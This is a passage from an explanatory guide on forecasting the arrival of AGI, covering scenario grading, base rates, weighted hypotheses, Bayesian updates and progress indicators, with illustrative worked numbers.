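The authors also have an interest in the result. Their reputations are tied to the scenario, and they chose the measures, estimated some of the real values and decided which predictions to drop. In their favour, they published their calculations and reported clear misses. They also kept public awareness in the score, although leaving it out would have raised the measured pace. In the comments on the August post by Lifland and colleagues, one author relayed a point from Twitter that people noticing AI does not make it improve faster, and conceded that they perhaps should have excluded this measure.

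Outside reviews of a scenario still require judgement. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded in autumn 2025 that the scenario's early predictions had been "substantially vindicated" and that reality was about a month behind. Some readers of the same results thought reality was well behind. Both descriptions can fit the facts, because a one-month delay after six months means that events moved at about 83% of the predicted pace.

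### Official scenarios to 2030

In early 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) outlined four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treated all four as plausible. In the scenario where progress slows, AI keeps improving but in 2030 is still an assistant that depends on people for direction. In *AI 2027*, AI has been doing its own research for three years by then.

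The two futures differ mainly in whether AI research accelerates as AI improves. In the slower one, shortages of chips, data or new ideas outweigh AI's help to researchers. Adoption alone would not distinguish the two, because on the normal-technology view even very capable AI would take decades to change most workplaces.

The OECD's scenarios contain few specific events, so they are less likely to be wrong in detail but harder to grade. A year of progress has still narrowed them down, because AI models have improved so much that a stall would now begin from a much higher level. The slower scenario remains possible if gains shrink from here.

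Presenting four scenarios doesn't mean that each has a 25% chance or that one in the middle is the best guess. Labels can also mislead, as "slow" did for the LEAP scenario that included household robots.

### A procedure for reading any scenario

A reader can get most of the value from a scenario by taking it apart in three steps.

1. Mark each claim as observed, extrapolated or conjectured. An observed claim was already true, on good evidence, when the authors wrote it. An extrapolated claim extends a measured trend. A conjectured claim depends on a guess about what people, governments or AI systems will do.
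2. Find the step on which the rest depends, by asking which later events would still happen without it.
3. Write down what should be visible if that step is happening, and by what date.

The passage "Mid 2026: China Wakes Up" is good for practice because its date has passed. The last column uses the authors' August 2026 assessment wherever they gave one.

| Claim in the passage | Type | What should be visible by mid-2026 | Result |
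|---|---|---|---|
| American export controls limit China's access to chips | Observed | Controls still in force | Already true in 2025 |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Extrapolated | Estimates from chip sales, smuggling and domestic production | Still reasonable, but poorly measured |
| China's best models are about six months behind | Extrapolated | Test scores of Chinese and American models | About seven months, though an earlier version of the post gave four |
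| China's leader begins to nationalise AI research | Conjectured | Companies sharing results, researchers moving, official orders | No sign of it |
| Over 80% of new chips go to a single zone beside a nuclear power station | Conjectured | Construction, power lines and chip deliveries | Unlikely without the decision above |
| Chinese spies prepare to steal OpenBrain's model | Conjectured | Very little before an attempt | Outsiders cannot check it |

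The extrapolated claims were fairly accurate, but the main conjecture, the decision to nationalise, was wrong. The shared research and the new zone both depend on that decision. Without it, spies could still steal a model and OpenBrain could still automate its own research. The failed conjecture is therefore strong evidence against the scenario's political story, but only weak evidence against its date for automated coding. The key evidence on that date is how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies.

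Setting the deadline in advance stops people from postponing a failed prediction indefinitely. In August, a defender of the scenario could have argued that China's decision to centralise its research was just late. But at 75% of the scenario's speed, an event due in the middle of 2026 should happen by about the start of December 2026, so that defence no longer works unless China has centralised its research in secret.

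## Combining the evidence into a probability distribution

To cover every route to AGI, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often similar efforts have succeeded. The forecaster can then divide the future into a few broad hypotheses, estimate the chance of AGI under each, and adjust the total for mistakes. The weights and probabilities in the example below are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

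### Base rates

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event using only a record of past successes and failures. His example was whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

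Most accounts date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so the field has gone 70 years without AGI. If each year is a trial, the chance that the next ten all fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81.

The chance of AGI within ten years is then 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) did the same calculation for the 16 years to 2036, got 20%, and argued that this was too high. Laplace's assumption implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The early figures also depend on the length of a trial, and the 91% becomes 99% if each trial is a month instead of a year.

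After 70 years without success, the length of a trial hardly matters, since 840 failed months give nearly the same 12% as 70 failed years. Measuring trials in researcher-years instead of calendar years matters much more. The number of AI researchers has grown so quickly that the next decade will contain a far larger share of all the researcher-years in history than of all the calendar years. When Davidson applied Laplace's rule to researcher-years, the 20% estimate rose to 71%.

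Davidson's alternative is a "semi-informative" prior, in which the forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first trial by comparing AGI with other projects. One comparison was with 11 major advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. If the first trial has a 1 in *k* chance of success and *n* trials have failed, the chance of success within the next *m* trials is

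*m* / (*k* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *k* is 2. Davidson preferred a *k* of about 300 for calendar years, with a plausible range from 100 to 1,000. The probability of AGI arriving in the next ten years is about 2.6% with a *k* of 300, 5.6% with 100 and 0.9% with 1,000.

The table shows Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The estimates in the last column count from 2000, around when researchers could first afford as much computing power as a human brain may use.

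| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power for the largest AI systems | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gave each type of trial a 30% weight, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% probability of AGI. Other choices that seemed reasonable gave probabilities from 1% to 18%.

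A commenter on the forum version of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, calls the method "useless" because AGI research had no clear first trial. Research is certainly not a series of identical trials, but Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, those models' estimates of the chance of success in the next trial were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

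A more serious weakness is that the method leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today it probably makes them too low. The base rate is still a useful check on very low forecasts. With a *k* of 300, seventy years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so a forecaster who gives a very low probability needs reasons other than past failure to think that AGI is extremely hard.

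### A mixture of three hypotheses

A forecaster can use the evidence that a base rate leaves out by weighting different accounts of how AI will develop. The example uses LEAP's standard for AGI but dates AGI's arrival to when such a system first exists, even if its developer has not released it. It also assumes that no government or company deliberately slows AI down.

| Hypothesis | Weight | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2050 |
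|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research feedback: AI speeds up its own development faster than chips and ideas run short | 35% | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| Steady progress: AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace | 40% | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| Stall: shortages or a missing ability hold AI back for years | 25% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| **Mixture** | 100% | **28%** | **54%** | **78%** |

Each figure in the bottom row is a weighted average. For 2030 it is

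0.35 × 60% + 0.40 × 15% + 0.25 × 2% = 27.5%.

The hypotheses must not overlap, so the forecaster needs a rule for mixed cases, such as a stall in 2028 followed by rapid feedback in 2033. One simple rule is to classify each possible future by what happens before the end of 2028.

Wiblin lists four uncertainties that divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years. They are a good guide to the weights. Two concern feedback: how many of a researcher's skills AI needs before it can improve itself, and whether a shortage of computing power would hold back even a fully automated laboratory. The other two are whether current models lack some crucial ability and how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. METR's November assessment of Anthropic supports giving research feedback substantial weight, but AI's poor results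 at inventing methods and running businesses are reasons not to give it most of the total. The stall hypothesis's 10% by 2035 is close to the 11% that Laplace's rule gives for the same period.

Changing the weights reveals which of them matters most.

| Feedback / steady / stall | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 / 40 / 25 (original) | 28% | 54% |
| 55 / 30 / 15 | 38% | 66% |
| 15 / 50 / 35 | 17% | 42% |
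| 35 / 60 / 5 | 30% | 62% |
| 35 / 20 / 45 | 25% | 46% |

Research feedback accounts for about three-quarters of the original 28% for 2030. Moving 20 points of weight between steady progress and a stall changes the 2030 figure by less than three points, but the 2035 figure by eight. The evidence about automated research therefore matters most for decisions about the next four years. For decisions about the mid-2030s, the evidence on messy work and missing abilities matters nearly as much.

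The chances within each hypothesis need the same test. Lowering the 60% to 45% reduces the 2030 total from 28% to 22%, while raising the stall hypothesis's 2% to 10% adds only two points.

### Averaging forecasts that share evidence

Forecasters can also combine published forecasts after adjusting them to the same definition and conditions. They should average the probabilities for each year rather than the dates. If one person is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain it will arrive in 2050, the average date is 2040, which both rule out. Averaging the probabilities gives a 50% chance of each date, which preserves the disagreement. This method also works for people who think AGI may never arrive and so can't give an average date.

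A simple average gives too much weight to evidence that several forecasters share. Suppose five forecasters put the probability of AGI by 2035 at 80%, 85%, 90%, 50% and 30%, and the first three rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic. The average of all five is 67%. Averaging the first three to get 85%, then averaging that with the other two, gives 55%. The forecaster has to judge how to form the groups, but doing so is usually better than ignoring the overlap.

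Statisticians have a formula for how much information overlapping estimates contain. If *n* equally good estimates have errors with a correlation of *r* between each pair, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, the 15 forecasts that FutureSearch tracks would be worth about 1.6 independent forecasts, and no number of extra forecasts with the same overlap could raise this above 1.7. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is probably high, given how much evidence the forecasters share.

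Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power as independent methods, and conclude that the evidence is stronger because all three have moved towards earlier dates. The methods do differ in who answers and how, but survey respondents and market traders see the same AI releases that modellers use as data. Agreement between the three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were fully independent.

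### Allowing for errors in the model

The mixture accounts for uncertainty between its three hypotheses but not for the chance that all three are poorly specified. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts include an adjustment for this kind of error. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probability that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The reasons included rough input data, some of it unchanged since December, and the possibility that AI's judgement and trustworthiness would improve more slowly than its technical skill.

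The correction has the same effect as adding another hypothesis, "the model is wrong", with a weight of 20%. If that hypothesis gives an Automated Coder a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035, then

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

Writing the correction this way requires the forecaster to state what they expect if the model fails. AGI is a harder milestone, so in this example the extra hypothesis might give it a 10% chance by 2030, 35% by 2035 and 60% by 2050. Giving that hypothesis the same 20% weight lowers the mixture's probabilities for those years from 28%, 54% and 78% to 24%, 50% and 74%.

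Allowing for a model's errors can make the AGI forecast earlier as well as later. Halstead also corrected the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI. The model left out AI's help with designing chips, so Halstead capped this period at two, five or ten years in most runs. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs to allow for unknown bottlenecks.

Eli Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to know in which direction to correct for unknown errors. An earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and Lifland moved the date to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026 Lifland still thought 2030 looked more accurate and made a smaller correction of the same kind to the new model. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected an even more capable system, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. If they are right, both corrections made the forecasts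 worse. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison of recent forecasts had expected too little progress, which is another reason not to assume that unknown errors always cause delay. If the extra hypothesis in the example gave AGI a 40% chance by 2030 and 65% by 2035, the totals would rise to 30% and 56%.

### The argument for broad timelines

In *Broad timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He gives two reasons. The first is that well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that those who disagree are very unlikely to be closer to the truth. The second is that the experts' own distributions are wide. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who is famous for short timelines, considered 2028 the most likely year for TED-AI but gave only a 27% chance that it would have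 arrived by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

Ord forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about three years to a hundred years away. In an interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says the best short answer to when AI will arrive is "We don't know".

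He adds that this does not allow officials to pick whichever date suits them. If some experts think a volcano could erupt within a year and others think it will take ten, a nearby town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava.

A broad range can also obscure evidence about whether AGI is likely to arrive early or late within it. Two forecasts could both have an 80% interval from 2028 to 2100, but call for very different preparations because one has a median of 2031 and the other a median of 2055. Ord concedes part of this, writing that "no idea when it will happen" undersells the information in a distribution like Kokotajlo's.

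Widening a forecast out of modesty can also make it less accurate. If the evidence supports an 80% chance and a forecaster says 50%, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, rises from 0.16 to 0.25. And if forecasters all move towards each other's views, their average gradually loses the separate knowledge that made it useful. To avoid such "deference cascades", one commenter on Ord's essay publishes probabilities close to the ones they reached before considering other people's views. Forecasters could publish their probabilities from both before and after this adjustment, so that others could average the independent ones.

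Ord is right about the tails, because nothing in the evidence rules out a long delay. His argument is less useful for deciding how much probability to put on the next few years. He wrote the essay in March and gave the interview in July, months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Evidence like that should change even a broad distribution, even if the probability of a long delay stays the same.

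### Conditions on policy, investment and chips

The worked example leaves out deliberate slowdowns. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a law, treaty or voluntary pause that holds back the leading companies, and that AGI would then have only a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. The overall chance falls from 50% to

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 42.5%.

The chance of a slowdown probably depends on how fast AI improves. Ord thinks an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence is more plausible than people assume, because leaders will be able to see the danger as systems get stronger. If so, a slowdown is most likely in the futures where AGI would otherwise come soonest. In that case, the forecaster should estimate the chance of a slowdown separately for each hypothesis and make it highest for research feedback.

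Chips and investment need different treatment because the weights already allow for them. A forecaster who gives a stall 25% partly because chips may run short would count that risk twice by also lowering the final probability for it. The forecaster can instead estimate how the weights would change if a shortage happened. They might become 20% for feedback, 35% for steady progress and 45% for a stall, which would lower the mixture's 2035 figure from 54% to 40% before any allowance for model error. The weights without a shortage would have to be slightly more favourable than the original ones, so that the two cases average to the original forecast.

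Forecasters also have to specify what a condition measures. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026, after the US tightened its restrictions. That reduces the supply in those countries but could leave more chips for American developers, so "if chip exports are restricted" is a poor condition for an AGI forecast. A better one would be "if the computing power available to the leading developer grows less than 1.5-fold a year until 2030". Similarly, for conditions about investment, a fall in what companies spend on data centres matters more than a fall in share prices.

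### Reporting the result

Ord warns that when people hear a single year, they treat it as the date after which they may complain that the event has not happened. Three percentiles give a much better idea of the forecast. A commenter on his essay suggests the 25th, 50th and 75th, and points out that American universities already describe their applicants' test scores with a range of this kind. The forecaster should publish them with the definition, the conditions and the date of the forecast. Drawing straight lines between the example's probabilities for 2030, 2035 and 2050, and extending the last line slightly, gives this report:

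This illustrative forecast, made on 5 December 2026, assumes that no law, treaty or voluntary pause substantially slows the leading developers. It gives the probability that an AI system will exist that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The system counts whether it exists inside or outside the company that developed it. The probability is 24% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2035 and 74% by the end of 2050, with the other 26% covering later dates and never. The 25th percentile is 2031, the median is 2035 and the 75th percentile is about 2051.

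For readers who dislike percentiles, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out the event before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. The example forecast would become "It could happen by 2030, it is about as likely as not by 2035, and it may take until after 2050." Anyone who wants to check the forecast later will also need the table of weights, since two people can reach the same median for opposite reasons.

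### Common errors

Ord lists 14 mistakes that people make about timelines. Several of them, and a few others, are easy to make while combining evidence:

- Forecasting what could happen instead of what will. A date that assumes development goes as fast as is technically feasible will usually be too early as an overall forecast.
- Confusing intelligence with the ability to do a job. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still lacks experience, contacts and trust, and guesses that reaching a senior level might take it anywhere from six months to 20 years. A forecast of AGI that can do senior jobs has to include that time.
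- Raising a probability because the outcome would be terrible. A 10% chance of AGI within two years may justify urgent preparation, but it is still 10%.
- Choosing the weights after seeing the answer. Writing them down before doing the calculation makes it harder to adjust them until the total feels right.
- Reporting more precision than the inputs have. The example's 27.5% comes from guesses that could easily be ten points out, so a change from 27% to 28% means nothing.

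## Monitoring progress and revising the forecast

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They compare the monitoring they have in mind to quantitative finance, where analysts feed many frequent, imperfect signals into several models at once. One person with a spreadsheet can do a modest version of this every three months:

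1. Save the current forecast with its definition, its conditions and the weight on each hypothesis.
2. For each indicator, write a question with a deadline, and estimate how likely each answer is under each hypothesis. Do this before seeing the result.
3. On a fixed day each quarter, enter the new readings and recalculate the weights.
4. Record how far each reading moved the forecast, so that a later correction to one reading leaves the others intact.
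5. Score the questions that have come due, for instance with the Brier score, and adjust the next round of estimates.

Scoring forecasts helps only if forecasters act on the results. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress in the first year. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. It is therefore worth checking whether past forecasts were too high or too low, as well as how far off they were.

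### Ten indicators

Sarma and colleagues group their indicators into five areas and match each area to a question on which forecasters disagree. For example, scores on unfamiliar reasoning problems are evidence about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, and the share of AI research that AI can do is evidence about how fast a takeoff might be. The table below adds messy work, which their list lacks, and omits dangerous capabilities, which are more relevant to security decisions than to forecasting when AGI will arrive. The thresholds in the last two columns are illustrative.

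| Indicator and recent reading | Source and frequency | How it can mislead | Moves AGI earlier | Moves AGI later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: computing power of AI chips sold, growing 2.5-fold a year | Epoch AI, quarterly figures | The chips may serve customers instead of research | Growth above 3.5-fold | Growth below 1.5-fold |
| Inputs: capital spending by five large technology companies, projected at over $800 billion for 2026 | Company accounts, quarterly | Investors may be wrong, or may be following AGI forecasts | Rises by another half in 2027 | Falls for two quarters in a row |
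| Capability: Epoch Capabilities Index, rising about 15 points a year | Epoch AI, after major releases | Programming and mathematics weigh heavily | More than 25 points in a year | Fewer than 8 points in a year |
| Capability: 80% time horizon, 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | METR, irregular | Tasks are clean, and too short for the best models | Doubles in under 3 months on longer tasks | Takes over 7 months to double |
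| Capability: scores on new kinds of reasoning problem | Test makers, when they release a new set | Developers may build software specially for the test | Near-human scores within weeks, without special software | Scores stay low for a year |
| Research: Anthropic's pace of progress, about twice its old rate | METR, one assessment so far | Covers well-specified tasks, with much evidence redacted | Above 3 times the old rate | Below 1.3 times |
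| Research: share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads, 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, irregular | Anthropic's own models do the rating, and easy work comes first | Above 50%, with the pace of progress still rising | Below 40% at the end of 2027 |
| Messy work: gap between clean and messy versions of the same assignments | No regular source, only scattered tests such as AA-Briefcase | Tests are few and use different scoring | Gap falls below one doubling | Gap widens over two generations of models |
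| Economy: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, $100 billion in July 2026 | Epoch AI, when companies disclose figures | Old products may be finding new customers | Grows fivefold in 2027 | Fails to double in 2027 |
| Economy: US output per hour, up 2.1% in a year | Bureau of Labor Statistics, quarterly | Interest rates and slow adoption affect it too | Above 4% a year for two years | Still about 2% in 2030, though this is weak evidence |

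The easiest things to measure are often the least directly related to AGI. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, but they mean that these signals are consistent and independent, not that they predict a date well. The gap between AI performance on clean tasks and on messy work would be far more informative about progress toward AGI, but nobody measures it regularly.

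Forecasters should check what makes up an aggregate figure, such as AI revenue, before reacting to it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. With such different rates, combined growth can rise even if neither company speeds up, because the faster-growing one makes up more of the total each year. For example, if one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another grows tenfold, starting with a tenth of their combined revenue, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

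Extrapolating from a short period of data is especially unreliable. In July, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing at an annualised rate of 8,400% for five and a half months. At that rate, it would match world GDP in early 2028.

Some indicators can support either an earlier or a later date for AGI. Wiblin reports that the cost of a given amount of computing power has fallen about 30% a year for a decade, yet the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half in the months after coding agents took off in December 2025. The rise suggests both that AI is becoming more useful, which points to an earlier AGI, and that chips are scarce, which points to a later one. An indicator like this belongs in the table only if the forecaster can say in advance which explanation a further rise would support.

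### A worked update

The illustrative mixture in the previous section gave a 35% weight to research feedback, 40% to steady progress and 25% to a stall, for a chance of about 28% that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. Suppose that one of the forecaster's questions is whether AI's scores on messy work will come within one doubling of its scores on clean work by the end of 2027.

A forecaster might give this a 70% chance under research feedback, because research is itself messy and an AI that greatly speeds it up has probably learned to cope with mess. The chance might be 40% under steady progress. Under a stall it might be only 10%, since a missing ability should show up in this kind of work. The rule for each hypothesis is

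new weight = old weight × chance of the observation ÷ total,

where the total is the sum of those products over all the hypotheses. Here it is 0.35 × 70% + 0.40 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 43%, which is also the overall chance that the scores catch up.

| | Before | If messy work catches up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research feedback | 35% | 57% | 18% |
| Steady progress | 40% | 37% | 42% |
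| Stall | 25% | 6% | 39% |
| **AGI by end of 2030** | **28%** | **40%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by end of 2035** | **54%** | **70%** | **42%** |

The last column uses the chances of a failure to catch up, which are 30%, 60% and 90%. Such a failure raises the probability of the stall hypothesis most, because that outcome is most likely under that hypothesis.

The two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the present one (0.43 × 40% + 0.57 × 18% ≈ 28%). If every result a forecaster can imagine would move the forecast earlier, either the estimates are wrong or the forecast should have moved already. Tadepalli accuses people of "suspiciously asymmetric" updates in November 2026, and writing down both columns in advance helps avoid that mistake.

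The published forecast also included a 20% weight on the model being wrong. If the observation is about as likely under that hypothesis as under the mixture, the weight stays at 20%, and the reported chance for 2030 rises from 24% to 34% or falls to 17%, depending on the observation. The result depends on the guessed likelihoods. For instance, raising the likelihood under steady progress from 40% to 60% reduces the mixture's new figure from 40% to 36%.

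Forecasters should also update the weights as time passes without AGI. If 2030 ends without it and nothing else has changed, the weights become 19% for feedback, 47% for steady progress and 34% for a stall, and the median moves from about 2035 to about 2041. The predicted date in a forecast with a long tail should move somewhat later as the early years pass, even though people often mock AGI forecasts for staying a fixed distance away.

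### Overreaction and justified revision, 2025 to 2026

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved later and then earlier within about a year. After the first reasoning models appeared, forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031, but a year later they expected it in November 2033. 80,000 Hours traces the pessimism of late 2025 to several disappointments. Training on mathematics and code had not taught models to book a flight or organise an event. More than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, and there weren't enough chips to multiply thinking time again. Then Claude Opus 4.5 and other coding agents won over programmers in December, and forecasts moved earlier.

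Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known reversal. In October he thought agents would take a decade to work, according to *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025). By January he thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, The Decoder reported. In February he described asking an agent in plain English for a video analysis dashboard, which it finished in 30 minutes. He said the program would have taken a whole weekend three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*).

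Karpathy was right to revise his view of coding agents, but his October statement was about agents that could be hired like an employee or intern, as Willison (2025) noticed at the time. Such an agent has to do more than program well. Moving an AGI date by several years because of Karpathy's reversal therefore required a further reason to think that the improvement would extend to an employee's other work, and there was little sign of this at the AI-run café and shop in mid-2026.

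Following the Epoch Capabilities Index would have helped a forecaster stay steady through both swings. Wiblin points out that the index had been rising at its faster rate since September 2024, and that GPT-5, which the public considered a flop, was on trend. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours judged that both swings had probably overshot. It suggested that models might have become good enough to be worth using at work, which can cause a burst of adoption even when the models improve steadily.

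That caution now looks slightly too strong. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, so at least one company really was accelerating during that winter's excitement. Nobody outside the company could have shown this in February. A forecaster who revised their forecast a little then and a lot in November was following the evidence, but made most of the revision nine months late.

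Some revisions during the swing were justified, in both directions. Before 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. This gave Greenblatt a specific reason to think very fast progress was less likely, independent of how people felt about GPT-5.

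In April 2026, AI Futures moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder earlier, citing a new version of METR's test, results from three more models, a doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4, and a lower requirement for the milestone. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from three years of work to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive. That change removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which take about six months at the new rate. A reader who was less impressed can add those six months back and keep the rest of the revision.

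The arguments for later dates also needed updating. One relied on Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning might be a millionth as efficient as pretraining. By February, 80,000 Hours had added that the data behind the estimate were thin and came from early reasoning models, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling five- to tenfold a year. Anyone who had moved their AGI forecast later because of the cost of reinforcement learning should have reversed at least part of that change.

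In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance, and Ege Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. The arrival of such robots would hardly help to choose between the two forecasters, since Kokotajlo's forecast implies at least as much, but the absence of superintelligence would help. For example, if one forecaster had given superintelligence a 50% chance and another 5%, and it did not arrive, someone who had trusted them equally should lower the weight on the first from 50% to 50 ÷ (50 + 95), or 34%.

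### When a benchmark saturates

How early a benchmark saturated can still be useful evidence. Todd had expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI reached 94% in September 2026. Forecasters should update once on that surprise. Later scores of 95% or 96% are about equally likely under every hypothesis, so they should not change the weight given to any of them.

Measurements lose precision before they stop being useful. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 60% chance that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be between about 15 and 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 contained that entire range, so the measurement alone could hardly show that the forecast was wrong.

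A replacement test has to be in use before the old one stops being informative. Sarma and colleagues recommend a portfolio of tests that lose their value at different rates, including tests with secret questions, tests with new questions every month and tests that software generates for each run. If several models have scores on both the old and new tests, a forecaster can try to join the two records. If three models' time horizons are all half as long on the new test as on the old, the forecaster can join the records by doubling the new figures. If the ratio varies between models, the forecaster should start a new trend line and accept a wider forecast range for a while.

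A list of indicators can go out of date. Early in 2026, a table by Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath and the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 as benchmarks on which AI was still well below expert level. But another chapter of the same work already reported a score of about 85% for one model on ARC-AGI-2, and FrontierMath was nearly solved by September.

Counts of real discoveries have no maximum score. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. But these counts also depend on how hard people look. OpenAI's hundreds of results in October appeared on one day because the company had given a model thousands of problems, so a monthly trend that included them would be very misleading.

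### When the evidence is inside a company

Company records hold the best evidence about automated research, such as how many experiments agents run, how often they fail and what kinds of problems researchers give them. Sarma and colleagues want companies to record these figures in a standard form, but they recognise that no company has much reason to share its figures first. Outside evaluators with access to a company can provide some of the missing information.

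METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the main example so far. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders still cannot check the calculations, but they know what evidence is missing, which a company's own announcement usually does not tell them.

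Access also showed that the public and private wording differed. Anthropic's public August report said AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3. When a company gives only an upper limit, a forecaster should consider values up to that limit.

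News reports also lose detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the finding that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago. The opening omits that METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks and has a wide range of plausible values. This summary is fair as a headline, but it is too confident to use as data in a forecast.

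When nobody can check a piece of evidence, a forecaster can discount it by allowing for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose the news about messy work catching up comes from a company's unpublished tests. The company would report success 90% of the time if the improvement were real and 20% of the time if it were not, perhaps because the tests were too easy. The chance of such a report is then 69% under feedback, 48% under steady progress and 27% under a stall. The report raises the mixture's chance of AGI by 2030 from 28% to 35%, while a reliable test would raise it to 40%.

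### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts of AGI can affect when it arrives. Optimistic ones attract money and staff, and alarming ones may bring regulation. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips. The chip industry then planned around it, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind the predicted pace.

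If investors build data centres because they have read that AGI is near, a forecaster who treats their spending as independent evidence that AGI is near is partly counting earlier forecasts twice. The spending still matters because it buys chips, so it should enter the forecast as computing power rather than as another expert opinion.

Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Lifland and colleagues accompanied their November dates with a call for an urgent pause, and more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for an international effort to make it possible to manage the speed of development. The earlier example gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 without a deliberate slowdown, 20% with one, and a 25% chance that one would happen, for an overall chance of 42.5%. If publishing the forecast raised the chance of a slowdown to 40%, the overall chance would fall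 to

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%.

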